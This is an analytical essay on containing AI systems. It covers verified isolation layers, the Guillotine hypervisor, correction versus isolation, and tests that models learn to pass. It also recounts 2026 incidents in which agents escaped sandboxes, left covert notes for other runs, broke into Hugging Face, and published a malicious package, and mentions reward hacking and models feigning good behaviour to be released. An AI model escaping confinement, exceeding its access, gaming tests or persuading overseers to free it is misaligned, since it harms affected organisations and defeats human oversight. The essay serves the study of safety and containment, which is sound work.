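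Write *s* for the state of the system before a step, *a* for the action the AI requests, *e* for the event that the layer lets out, and *s′* for the state afterwards. The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) that has to hold at every step. For an agent that reads files, it might be "if *e* is a read, the file is in the workspace". When the layer refuses a request, *e* is an event with no effect, which satisfies the policy trivially. The aim is to prove that

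for every sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, …, and every step *i*, Π(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*, *eᵢ*, *sᵢ*₊₁) holds.

The result does not depend on a model's alignment or planning ability, because the proof covers every sequence of actions the model could request. The proof assumes nothing about the model's output except its type, an approach verification researchers call "havoc" semantics.

Proving such a statement directly about working software is awkward. The method therefore uses a simplified specification of the layer, for which Dafny, the proof-checking language, confirms that the policy holds under any sequence of actions. The remaining task is to connect the specification to a detailed model of the real program. Three conditions do this:

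- The program and the specification start in matching states.
- Whenever the program takes a step in response to an action, the specification can take a step in response to the same action, with a matching event and a matching state afterwards.
- If the specification's step satisfies its policy, the program's matching step satisfies the real policy.

For any run of the program, under any AI, the starting states match, and the second condition lets us build a matching run of the specification one step at a time, using the same actions. Every step of that matching run satisfies the specification's policy, because Dafny has confirmed that the policy holds for all sequences. By the third condition, every step of the program's run therefore satisfies the real policy.

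The framework is PocketFlow, which its developer advertises as a 100-line program. The verified version has four types of action. Its policy lets an agent read only files in the workspace, use only approved tools and take only a set number of steps. The project covered two example agents, one that reads files and one that searches documents to answer questions. Dafny took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to check each path through them, then translated the verified code into Python. When tested with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events.

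Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, but nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, because Dafny checks each proof mechanically. Someone still has to check that Claude proved the right property. In the main version of the process, Claude wrote the safety property without seeing the agent's code, so that it couldn't just describe what the code already did. Further checks involved deliberately damaging each proof to see whether Dafny would reject it.

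Users still have to trust several things the proof does not cover, including Dafny and its translation into Python, the small piece of code that converts the model's text into typed actions, and effect exclusivity itself. The formal model also leaves out timing, hardware faults and what happens when several processes run at once. *Containment Verification* recommends putting a sandbox underneath to limit the damage from such gaps.

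The theorem holds no matter how capable the AI is, but a more capable model may be better at finding flaws in the parts of the deployment that the theorem doesn't cover.

The guarantee also weakens as the listed actions get broader. If one of them is "run any command", the proof shows little more than that the agent can run any command. Claude Code and Codex do much of their work by running commands, so the method would help least with the agents that most need isolation, unless someone could divide command execution into narrower actions. Extending the method to larger frameworks, which have many more action types than PocketFlow, is future work.

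### Isolation down to the hardware

Guillotine, a hypervisor design by Mickens and colleagues, starts with the hardware, which the PocketFlow proof takes for granted. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. It ordinarily shares a processor with the programs it confines, and information can leak between them through the shared parts. A hostile AI might use such leaks to study how it is confined.

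Guillotine would give the hypervisor and the model separate processor cores and separate memory, with no physical connection from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. To use the network or a disk, the model would have to leave a request in a small shared area, and the hypervisor would examine it before acting. The hypervisor could also freeze the model, inspect its memory and stop it from adding code to itself. Because the hypervisor would do less than a normal one, Mickens and colleagues think engineers could formally verify it, as others have done for a small operating-system core called seL4.

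The design has six levels of isolation. At the first, the model works under the normal restrictions, and the second adds tighter limits or more logging. The third removes the model's access to every device, but staff can still examine it. The fourth cuts the power and disconnects the cables. The fifth damages the cables so that someone has to replace them, and the sixth destroys the equipment by fire, flooding or other means.

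Seven administrators control the isolation level. Five must agree to loosen it, but three are enough to tighten it. A model would therefore have to persuade five of the seven, either to gain more freedom or to stop the others from restricting it further. The drawback is that three mistaken administrators could destroy a harmless system.

Companies would need a reason to pay for all this. Mickens and colleagues want the law to require such a hypervisor for models that pose systemic risk, with in-person inspections and reduced liability for companies that comply. In *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, the security writer Schneier (2025) introduces the proposal as a response to AI safety policies that lack robust technical enforcement. One of his readers asked how anyone could confine an AI when people can't even secure computers against human hackers. Breaches of real sandboxes and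 a theoretical proof that perfect containment of a superintelligence is impossible give that doubt some weight.

Mickens and colleagues describe no working prototype, and they acknowledge that their discussion is speculative because the systems it is meant for did not exist. They also do not specify how the "misbehaviour detector", which is supposed to signal when the model acts maliciously, would work, but treat it as a black box that the rest of the design has to rely on. The separate cores and memory would work without it, but raising the isolation level in time requires recognising dangerous behaviour, which is part of the problem that isolation was supposed to avoid.

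### Harms that nobody specified

Critics can object that a boundary stops only the harms someone thought to specify. Suppose a company's policy lets an agent make payments of up to $5,000 to approved suppliers, and the agent pays one supplier twice for the same delivery. Both payments satisfy the policy, so the company loses money even if the isolation layer has been proven to enforce the policy.

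In the Claude Cowork leak, the product followed an attacker's instructions and sent files out through a connection it was allowed to use. Anthropic now tells Cowork users that isolation protects their computer and network but "doesn't change what Claude can read or do through the access you've granted".

*Containment Verification* reports another example from its own experiments. The agent that searches documents was supposed to open only approved ones, but the template for its safety policy had entries for files and tools and none for documents. In runs where Claude could see the agent's code, it noticed the mismatch and left the tool entry empty. The rule that the agent may use only approved tools was then always true, because the list of tools used was always empty. Dafny accepted the proof and the specification passed all the quality checks, even though nothing in it restricted which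 documents the agent opened. In runs where Claude couldn't see the code, it used the tool entry to stand for documents, so the rule did restrict which ones the agent could open.

Defenders of isolation reply that developers should grant less access. An agent with no way to send files to an outside account can't misuse that ability, whether or not anyone foresaw the misuse. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from the Cowork leak. It had thought of its list of approved sites as a list of destinations, but realized that approving a site lets the agent use every function the site offers.

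Supporters of isolation also point out that people can read a policy. A supplier, an auditor or a regulator can read a company's payment rules, notice that nothing prevents double payment and ask for a rule that the isolation layer pays each invoice number only once. Nobody can read a model's weights in this way. Once added, the rule also applies to every later model behind the same layer, whereas a fix made by training may have to be repeated for each new model.

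This is a good reply for harms that consist of a recognisable action, such as sending out files, deleting a database or moving money. It is much weaker when the harm lies in the content of something permitted. *Containment Verification* says that its method can't address truthfulness, deception or manipulation, and leaves those to methods that act on the model. Suppose an approved supplier bills the company for sixty hours of work that took forty. The invoice is new and the amount is under the limit, so rules about payees, invoice numbers and amounts won't catch it. The company can have a person check the invoice or rely on the agent's judgement, in which case the agent's disposition matters again.

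## The case for correcting the system and isolating it only meanwhile

People who would rather correct a model point out that isolation leaves it unchanged. Suppose a developer sells the agent that tried forty times to leave its folder. The developer's own sandbox contained it, but a thousand customers now run the model on machines the developer has never seen, some with the sandbox switched off. To isolate the model, the sandbox has to work on every one of those machines. If the developer retrains the model before selling it, every copy has the change.

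A rule in an isolation layer carries over to later models, while a correction to one model applies everywhere that model runs. Large AI developers have reason to want both, since they replace their models often and sell each one widely. But developers also tend to loosen restrictions over time, so a tendency that is harmless under this year's restrictions may not stay harmless under next year's.

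Blocked attempts may also stop attracting attention, because people have little reason to investigate an attempt that did no harm. After a few weeks of forty blocked attempts a day, an engineer might reasonably filter them out of the daily report, and the company would lose its best early warning of what the agent would do without the sandbox. Claude Code's users similarly grew tired of approval requests, though a security team that treats every blocked attempt as an incident need not become inattentive.

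### Confinement and motivation

A system is safe by confinement if it does no harm because harmful options are unavailable or would fail, and safe by motivation if it would reject those options even when they were available and would work. While a system is confined, an observer may be unable to tell which kind of safety it has.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, describes the choice an AI faces in a way that shows why. An AI "goes rogue", in his terms, when its best rogue option beats its best cooperative one. How good the rogue option looks depends on the chance of success, but also on how much the AI wants what it would gain, how much it dislikes the means, and how much it dislikes what follows from failure. Carlsmith puts this in words, but it is easy to write down. Let *p* be the chance of success as the system estimates it, *G* the gain, *L*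 the loss if it fails, *M* its aversion to the means and *C* the value it places on cooperating. It goes rogue when

*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L* − *M* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > (*C* + *L* + *M*) / (*G* + *L*).

With invented values of 100 for *G*, 20 for *L*, 5 for *M* and 10 for *C*, the threshold is 35/120, or about 29%. Isolation that cuts the chance of success to 10% stops the attempts, and the developer sees perfect behaviour. The system's aims have not changed, so if a misconfiguration raises the chance to 50%, the system will make an attempt.

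Suppose that training raises *M* from 5 to 95. The threshold becomes 125/120, which no probability can exceed, so the system would refuse even if it were certain to succeed. Its motivations alone would keep it safe, and the developer could remove the isolation. If training raised *M* only to 50, the threshold would be about 67%. The developer would still need isolation, although weaker isolation would be enough.

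Present-day agents may not weigh their chances of getting past a barrier before they act. An agent that retries a blocked command forty times may simply be persisting with its task. In that case, the developer can still see the tendency while the agent is confined, which is better than having confinement hide it. The more a system weighs its chances, the less developers can learn about its aims from its good behaviour in confinement.

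Relying on an AI's motivations for safety has its own difficulty, which Carlsmith describes in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. A developer can't check that an AI would refuse a catastrophic option without really offering it, and if the AI accepts, there may be no second try. The developer has to infer what the AI would do from its behaviour in cases that are safe to test. Carlsmith doesn't think this is hopeless in principle. For example, he is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, even if the friend has never had one. But AI systems are harder to understand than friends, and some might deliberately behave well while people are collecting the evidence.

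Those who favour correction accept the kind of inference that defenders of isolation distrust, but reply that isolation only postpones that inference. People build these systems to use them, and a system that does valuable work will eventually have options that its developer trusts it to refuse.

### Boxing a system while aligning it

On the staged view, isolation gives developers time to find out what is wrong with a model and retrain it. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* (2022), an essay from a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a procedure for this. The developer trains the system inside a secure box and then tests it in stages. The first tests are automated and report little more than a percentage, and the next are experiments that look for specific signs of bad intent. Researchers then inspect the model's internal workings with coarse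 tools, and later with finer ones that look for deception. If the model fails at any stage, the developer retrains or shelves it.

The tests come in this order because the essay's main concern is social engineering, in which the AI manipulates the people who study it into letting it out. Every channel through which researchers learn about the system is also a channel through which it can influence them, and a long conversation gives it far more opportunity to do so than a percentage does. The essay even recommends that, for a sufficiently capable model, a developer should usually remove a researcher or an inspection tool rather than add one. This creates a problem for the staged view, because tight isolation protects the researchers but also limits what they can learn, and without a diagnosis they can't target the retraining.

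A model that passes every test may leave the box, but the essay advised keeping it there. Because so little was known about alignment, it recommended repeating the tests, at least until there was a breakthrough. It also expected that overconfident managers or a race with competitors would force the researchers to release the model anyway.

Samuel Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful in his essay *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). Bumpers are the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. Bowman doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt will succeed, but he thinks developers can still catch the failures and try again. His plan is for early AGI, meaning systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields.

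The bumpers are several largely independent ways of detecting misalignment. Before release, they include audits of the model's internal computations, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and prompts that take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. After release, the developer monitors for warning signs that the earlier checks missed. Bowman doesn't think any one of these is reliable enough alone, but he expects half a dozen good ones to catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in systems of this kind. To get past them all, a model would have to keep its harmful intention out of both its internal representations and its written reasoning, and distinguish real opportunities to act on it from many staged ones.

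The cycle runs as follows:

1. The developer starts with a base model and fine-tunes it to be helpful, harmless and honest, auditing it at several points along the way.
2. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the approximate cause, for example by reading training logs, testing earlier saved copies or running small experiments.
3. The developer rewinds the training as far as necessary, changes whatever seems to have caused the fault, and trains again.
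4. This continues until the audits find nothing more. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer changes plan and tries to explain why alignment looks intractable.
5. The developer releases the model under monitoring, and any serious warning sign sends it back to step 2.

In step 2, Bowman wants a response that treats the cause of the misalignment "rather than simply masking the first symptoms". In an easy case, the cause might be a badly designed reward or a batch of poorly labelled data. In his real example, partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on programming tasks to earn rewards. Anthropic reduced the problem by adjusting its fine-tuning, but Bowman concedes that the released model still took frustrating shortcuts. A later example is from 2026, when Anthropic rewound Claude Mythos Preview's training.

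Bowman hypothesizes that the cycle will usually end after fairly few rounds, and that a model that gets through it is then very likely to be aligned. He expects both parts of this hypothesis to start failing once systems are well beyond human experts. In April 2025 he wrote that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. GPT-6.1 Astra fits that claim, since OpenAI's internal tests caught its faults before release. But the incidents of summer 2026 happened *during* tests. A developer who relies on catching faults needs a safe place to provoke them, so the plan depends on isolation more than the bowling image suggests.

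Carlsmith gives the staged view a longer timescale. He expects restrictions to work best on early systems that are not yet superintelligent. Developers could use these restricted systems to do much of the research on how to shape motivations, and would need a mature science of the subject by the time they built anything far more capable. He writes that heavy reliance on restriction "should be temporary", though the restrictions themselves can stay. He advises pursuing both restriction and the shaping of motivations as far as possible, so that each protects against failures in the other.

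### Quarantine and prison

Quarantine is the gentler comparison. A health authority confines someone who may be infectious to protect others, without having to accuse that person of anything. The confinement ends when a known incubation period runs out or a test comes back clear. Waiting works because an infection usually becomes apparent or passes. A stored model's weights don't change, so waiting is no reason to release it. The comparison suits the first days after an incident, such as when OpenAI stopped its research runs to find out what had happened. After that, isolation would have no natural end unless the model was corrected.

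Two purposes of imprisonment, incapacitation and rehabilitation, correspond roughly to isolating an AI and correcting it. Incapacitation prevents crimes by keeping an offender away from possible victims. It is justified by a forecast of danger, usually together with a proven offence, and ends when the sentence does or when the danger seems to have passed. Rehabilitation aims to change the offender. It is justified by the prospect of success and ends when somebody judges that the offender has changed. This is hard to judge because prisoners know what a parole board hopes to see. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that a prisoner can have strong reasons to comply with a prison's aims without sharing them. An AI that understood its situation could similarly behave well just to get released.

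Prisons also punish, and Carlsmith thinks developers should be very wary of punishing AI systems. He worries about the ethics of threatening beings that may have moral status, and about a future in which powerful agents set out to make things worse for one another. Retraining a model after bad behaviour counts as punishment in his sense only if developers do it mainly because the AI would dislike it.

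Both analogies fail because a developer can copy, edit and rerun a model, which makes rehabilitation more promising for a model than for a person. A parole board can't replay a prisoner's crime with one detail changed, but a developer can restart a model from the same point a thousand times, changing the instructions in one batch and the available files in another, to find out which of them brings on the behaviour. The developer can also run these tests on copies saved during training to see when the tendency appeared. Carlsmith notes that experiments on people are slow, expensive and limited by ethics and law, and he expects AI systems to undergo far more behavioural testing than even people in the most sensitive jobs do. If a correction goes wrong, the developer can restore the earlier copy.

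Copying also makes a mistaken release much worse. Suppose a prison system releases 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of reoffending. About ten will reoffend. If a developer releases 1,000 copies of one model, with a 1% chance that the correction failed, the expected number of unsafe copies is also ten, but there is a 99% chance that none is unsafe and a 1% chance that all of them are. A customer who fine-tunes a corrected model may also weaken the correction, and the model's good record comes from before that change.

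If AI systems have interests that matter morally, correcting them and isolating them could both wrong them. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain whose makers confine her to secure virtual environments, thwart her attempts to leave and erase thoughts they disapprove of. They argue that confining Emma wrongs her because she is innocent, and that reshaping her beliefs and goals is a kind of brainwashing. *AI Welfare Risks* similarly argues that restrictions on behaviour and reinforcement learning could each harm near-future systems. One reply is that an unsafe AI would be a greater evil. Bradley and Saad answer that people have often excused atrocities against outsiders this way, and that we normally set a very high bar for harming some individuals to benefit others, though they don't claim that alignment could never be justified. *Understand, align, cooperate*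 argues that safety versus welfare is a false choice because many of the best measures protect both people and AI systems, though it admits there are real tensions. The moral argument doesn't favour isolation over correction, since it counts both as wrongs. At most, it gives developers a reason to confine such a system no longer than they have to.

### Learning to pass the tests

A developer who retrains a model until the fault disappears from the tests may have taught it only to pass them. Bowman concedes that each round of his cycle applies some selection pressure in favour of misaligned models that the bumpers can't detect. He thinks a developer with a full set of excellent bumpers could plausibly repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three bumpers and bad luck, a handful of rounds could let a misaligned model through.

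Matt MacDermott offers a partial answer in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, each with a 10% chance of producing an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model that fails needs only a tiny change to its weights to pass. If the developer penalizes the model during training for failing the test, MacDermott expects the result to be aligned only about 10% of the time, because the training removes the signs of misalignment without correcting the misalignment itself.

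Now suppose the developer runs the test only at the end, discards any model that fails and starts again with another idea. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and nine of those pass. Nine of the 90 misaligned models also pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. MacDermott compares this with looking for a French speaker by stopping strangers until one can translate a sentence, which will probably find a real speaker. Putting the sentence on a poster and offering a prize for translating it will instead find whoever looks it up first.

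A 50% chance of alignment is far too low for release, but if the tests' errors are independent, passing a second test of the same quality would raise the chance to 90%, and passing a third would raise it to nearly 99%. This is why Bowman wants many separate bumpers. Adding tests also means more training runs. The developer would need between five and six runs on average to get a model that passes one test, and about eleven to get one that passes two. If the tests all miss the same misaligned models, the extra tests add nothing.

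MacDermott admits that the method does little when good ideas are rare and tests are poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A reader of his essay added that the ideas would probably succeed or fail together. If none of them works, the developer still gets a pass eventually, after ten tries on average with the single test, and the model that passes is misaligned. A long run of failures is therefore a reason to distrust the eventual pass, and developers should keep count of them. This makes Bowman's rule about changing plan after repeated failures useful, and he also suggests adding new bumpers late in a long process.

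His cycle falls between MacDermott's two cases. The developer doesn't train directly on the audits, but uses the failed audit to decide what to change, so the next attempt isn't random either. If the audit leads the developer to a faulty reward and the developer fixes it, the audit remains a fair test of the next model. If the developer just adds examples of good behaviour in the situations that the audit used, that is close to putting up the poster. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to MacDermott, adds that some measures of alignment are better used in training and others held in reserve. Developers need experiments to learn how often retraining removes a real tendency, and a developer who has trained on every available test will have trouble finding out.

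### How temporary isolation ends

Suppose a company isolates a faulty model more strictly "until we fix it". The incidents stop, and the team that was going to find the cause moves to the next model. Each month without an incident makes the repair look less urgent, so the fault stays even though nobody decided to leave it in place. OpenAI's September pause partly fits this pattern, because OpenAI restarted with tighter restrictions but reported no change to the model. Those restrictions could remain for years while the tendency that led to them goes uncorrected.

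The 2022 essay on boxing predicted the opposite failure, in which managers end the isolation before the researchers have finished the correction. Both failures are believable, and which is more likely probably depends on how much the isolation burdens the company. Blocking a training environment's internet access is a nuisance that researchers can work around, so the block can stay in place indefinitely while they put off the correction. Withholding a finished model costs the company sales every day, so managers are under pressure to declare the correction a success.

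The staged approach can succeed even if the restrictions stay in place, and Carlsmith would keep them even around a model he trusted. The approach fails if the developer never corrects the model, or relaxes the restrictions as though it had. To guard against both, the developer could state at the start what finding would end the isolation, who decides, and when it will shelve the model if retraining keeps failing. These terms are easier to agree on before there is a release date to meet.

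## Whether isolation holds as systems become more capable

A developer who isolates a model while correcting it needs the isolation to last until the correction is done. This is harder to count on as models get better at computer security, and some theorists argue that it is impossible for a capable enough system.

### A proof about programs in general

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that nobody can, even in principle, fully contain an AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people. Their proof rests on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this for every program and every input.

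They represent the AI as a program *R*. It takes the state of the world, *D*, as its input and acts on the world through its output, *R*(*D*). The AI is containable, in their sense, if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and always answers correctly whether running *R* on *D* would harm people. The proof that no such procedure exists goes as follows:

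1. Suppose that Harm exists and works for every program and every input.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, where *T* only computes and has no effect on the outside world.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* and, once that has finished, does something that harms people.
4. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm harms people. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never gets to the harmful part.
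5. So by asking Harm about HaltHarm, one learns whether *T* finishes on *I*.
6. This works for any *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Harm therefore can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate any other program and has at least one way of harming people.

Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and deletes a company's customer records if it finds one. Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists, and mathematicians have still not proved it. Determining whether this program is harmful would require settling the conjecture. But if the program runs in a sandbox without permission to delete records, the records are safe whether or not the conjecture is true.

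The sandbox works because it doesn't rely on prediction. The proof defines containment as blocking every harmful action and no harmless ones, but real sandboxes often block harmless actions, such as Codex's attempt to download a package it needed. A developer who accepts such mistakes can avoid the halting problem. For example, no method can determine for every program whether it will ever finish, but a developer can find out whether a program finishes within a million steps by running it for that long. The developer can then reject every program that takes longer, including some that would have done no harm.

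The proof also rules out only a procedure that works for all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues note that the halting result leaves many particular programs predictable, and that engineers have formally verified restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling. The proof about the PocketFlow framework is another example.

Alfonseca and colleagues answer that such restrictions are no use for a superintelligence. They argue that people would want one for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, and that a system that takes in the state of the world and can run any program is too general for the available methods of verification. This is a serious objection, but it concerns how useful a restricted system would be, which the theorem doesn't settle. The theorem also doesn't depend on the AI being intelligent. The same reasoning applies to software in any general-purpose programming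 language, and companies isolate such software every day, though imperfectly. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that containment is possible with an error rate that can be made as small as one likes but never zero. The error rate developers can achieve against a capable AI is therefore a practical question.

### Talking the way out

Even a sandbox with no technical flaws needs people to run it, and an AI might persuade one of them to let it out. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried this out as a game over text chat, in which one person plays a confined AI and must persuade another, the gatekeeper, to release it.

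According to the online forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky played five games against people who had approached him, each of whom had to listen for at least two hours. Another player, Justin Corwin, played 26 games against people he had approached himself, with no time limit. Both won many of their games but not all.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on containing superintelligence, suggests that Yudkowsky's AI-box games may have helped convince the early AI safety community that containment was not worth pursuing. The games are weak evidence for that view, because only two people played the AI and the gatekeepers had nothing real to lose. Yudkowsky never published his transcripts, so nobody can check whether his arguments would work on trained staff. The games do show that a sensible person can be persuaded to open the box. They may also understate the danger,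 since a real superintelligence might be far more persuasive than either player.

The games also had only one gatekeeper, whereas a developer can require several people to agree. In the Guillotine design, five of seven administrators must approve any loosening of the restrictions. If an AI had a 20% chance of persuading each administrator, independently of the others, it would persuade at least five about 0.5% of the time. If the chance were 50%, it would succeed about 23% of the time. Such a rule therefore protects well against a moderately persuasive system but much less well against a very persuasive one, especially if an argument that convinces one administrator tends to convince the others.

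### Layers and physical limits

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, doesn't expect any single barrier to hold. He takes his model from nuclear power stations, which are designed mainly to keep a chain reaction at a safe level and have outer barriers in case that fails. He proposes four levels of defence for an AI:

1. a design that fails safely
2. limits on the AI's abilities, with circuit breakers that stop it if it starts to improve itself or turns against its owners
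3. isolation from the outside world
4. last-resort measures against an AI that has already escaped

Turchin lists more than 50 measures and argues that together they could give a fairly high chance of containing an AI of about human ability, even if each is fragile. If barriers fail independently, ten that each stop only half of all escape attempts would let through about one attempt in a thousand. But if all ten run on the same machine, one flaw in it could defeat them all.

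He also wants people to use the most powerful systems sparingly. If each use carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error, 1,000 uses have about a 90% chance of producing none. He thinks containment is bound to fail over an unlimited number of uses. He doesn't expect these defences to contain a superintelligence, so he values the box mainly as a way to stop the AI inside from becoming one.

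Vermeer and Heitzenrater are more hopeful. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a summary of their report for RAND, an American research organisation, they hypothesise that people can build practical safeguards even against a superintelligence, because it would still have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They want security engineers to treat it like any other attacker, by stating what it can do and then designing defences that rely on those limits.

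In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan tries to intercept. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once. For any intercepted text and any possible message of the same length, exactly one key would turn the message into that text, and every key is equally likely. AIvan can therefore learn only the message's length from the text, however intelligent it is.

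Intelligence alone can't break a properly used one-time pad, but the pad only keeps a message secret. A company that isolates an agent still wants it to work, so the company has to receive the agent's output and act on some of it, and a one-time pad doesn't make that output safe to act on. The people who hold the key might also be persuaded to give it away. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is never certain to succeed and risks exposing the attacker, and they recommend controls that need several people's approval.

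The essay on hardening argues that people have already defeated many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet attack crossed an air gap, the physical separation between a computer and outside networks, and an attacker can get around shielding and encryption by manipulating people. The essay also argues that there would probably not be time to improve defences if AI advanced quickly. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect good defences to slow an attacker, force it to use more resources and make detection more likely, so that people have time to respond, though they don't claim that any defence is perfect. This only works if someone is watching and acts on what they see, which was a weak point in 2026. A separate RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, concludes that containing a loss of control incident requires advances in technical AI safety.

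### The incidents of 2026

The agents involved in the incidents of 2026 were far from superintelligent. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, traces OpenAI's case back to about April, when agents in its training and evaluation systems began looking for a way onto the internet. They found one in late May, through previously unknown flaws in a software service they were supposed to use. They also used the service as a message board to leave notes for agents in separate runs.

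OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. Raftari (2026) reports in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that an internal team had seen both the messages and the forbidden internet access by 26 May. Monitoring detected agents scanning the network on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. According to Green, the security team did not act until 4–5 July, when the agents' traffic crashed the service. The team then rebuilt the service without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks.

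Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Its staff had first seen agents using the internet nearly eight weeks earlier.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with the outside evaluator, Irregular, had left the internet connection open, so Claude hadn't needed to break out. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another,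 it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

| Case | General cause | When | Scale | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Isolation broken | May to July | Hundreds of agents, 41 Hugging Face machines | Early signs seen in May, link made on 20 July |
| Anthropic | Isolation misconfigured at an outside evaluator | April onwards | Six runs, three organisations | Anthropic's own review, 23–24 July |
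| Google | Isolation misconfigured at an outside evaluator | May | Three organisations | Notification in late July, public in September |
| UK AI Security Institute | Access deliberately open | Reported in August | Agents used fake online personas to approach real people and companies | Reported by the institute itself |
| OpenAI research model | Isolation misconfigured | 20 September | Limited internet access | OpenAI, which paused training the same day |

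Irregular also ran the Google evaluation, so the Google and Anthropic cases are not fully independent evidence about how often such mistakes happen. In both, a fictional target had the same name as a real company. Google says that its Gemini model stopped in all three instances, though only after it had gained access. Meta had an incident in the past year or so too, according to Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security there and spoke about it in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*

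Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) describes agents gaining improper access to people and companies while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this could happen without the sandbox failing. A stronger sandbox wouldn't have helped unless it also removed that access, which the test was meant to include.

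Only six runs out of 141,006, about one in 23,500, were involved, but three organisations were broken into. By Turchin's arithmetic, if each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious error, the chance of getting through 141,006 runs without one is less than one in a million. He advised using powerful systems a limited number of times, but developers run them repeatedly, partly because training and testing depend on repetition.

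The real totals are probably higher than those in the table. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its review had missed because it left out some sessions. Raftari concludes that a clean audit is weak evidence unless the auditor can show that it covered everything. *What Also Happened*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it has notified dozens of outside parties. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are between them looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, many of which may turn out to be trivial.

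Most of these facts also come from the companies. Mickens, one of Guillotine's designers, told the Harvard Gazette that the companies' explanations are plausible but that outsiders can't tell whether anything was left out. He understands why a company wouldn't publish a detailed description of its sandbox, though he would like more people to be able to look for flaws.

The time it took to notice the breaches is as worrying as the breaches themselves. Anthropic found its first three incidents about three months after the earliest of them and took eight months to find the fourth. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. OpenAI was much faster in September, catching the research model on the day of the incident. A sandbox failure that lasts an hour is far less dangerous than one that lasts two months, so faster detection may matter more than any single repair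 to a sandbox.

### Careless engineering or capable agents

Many security specialists think OpenAI and Anthropic simply did a bad job. In The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*, the security expert Keirstead said that high-security tests normally put the sandbox behind a "hardware data diode", a device that lets data travel in only one direction. He also thought that proper monitoring would have triggered an alarm as soon as an agent got out. Saxe told ChinaTalk that the industry knew this could happen and didn't take basic measures to prevent it.

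TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome at Hugging Face. It discusses a proposed scale for how strictly a sandbox enforces each limit. At 0, there is no enforcement, and at 1, the confined program can ignore the limit. At 2, the program can't get around the limit from inside, but an operator could change it. At 3, the core of the operating system enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it is set. The sentence in Claude's prompt about having no internet access would score 0.

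The Anthropic incidents fit this explanation well. Claude used basic techniques and left through an open path, and checking the connection before the test would have revealed the mistake. OpenAI's case fits less well, because its agents found flaws that nobody had known about. But OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier, and acting on them could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

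Others put more weight on what the agents can do. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, agrees with an experimenter who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong cyber skills. The experimenter reached this view after GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model built for security work, repeatedly escaped a standard virtual machine that many companies would consider good isolation. Mickens likewise thinks developers need new kinds of hardware and software, and recalls that some people dismissed his group's work as science fiction only a year earlier.

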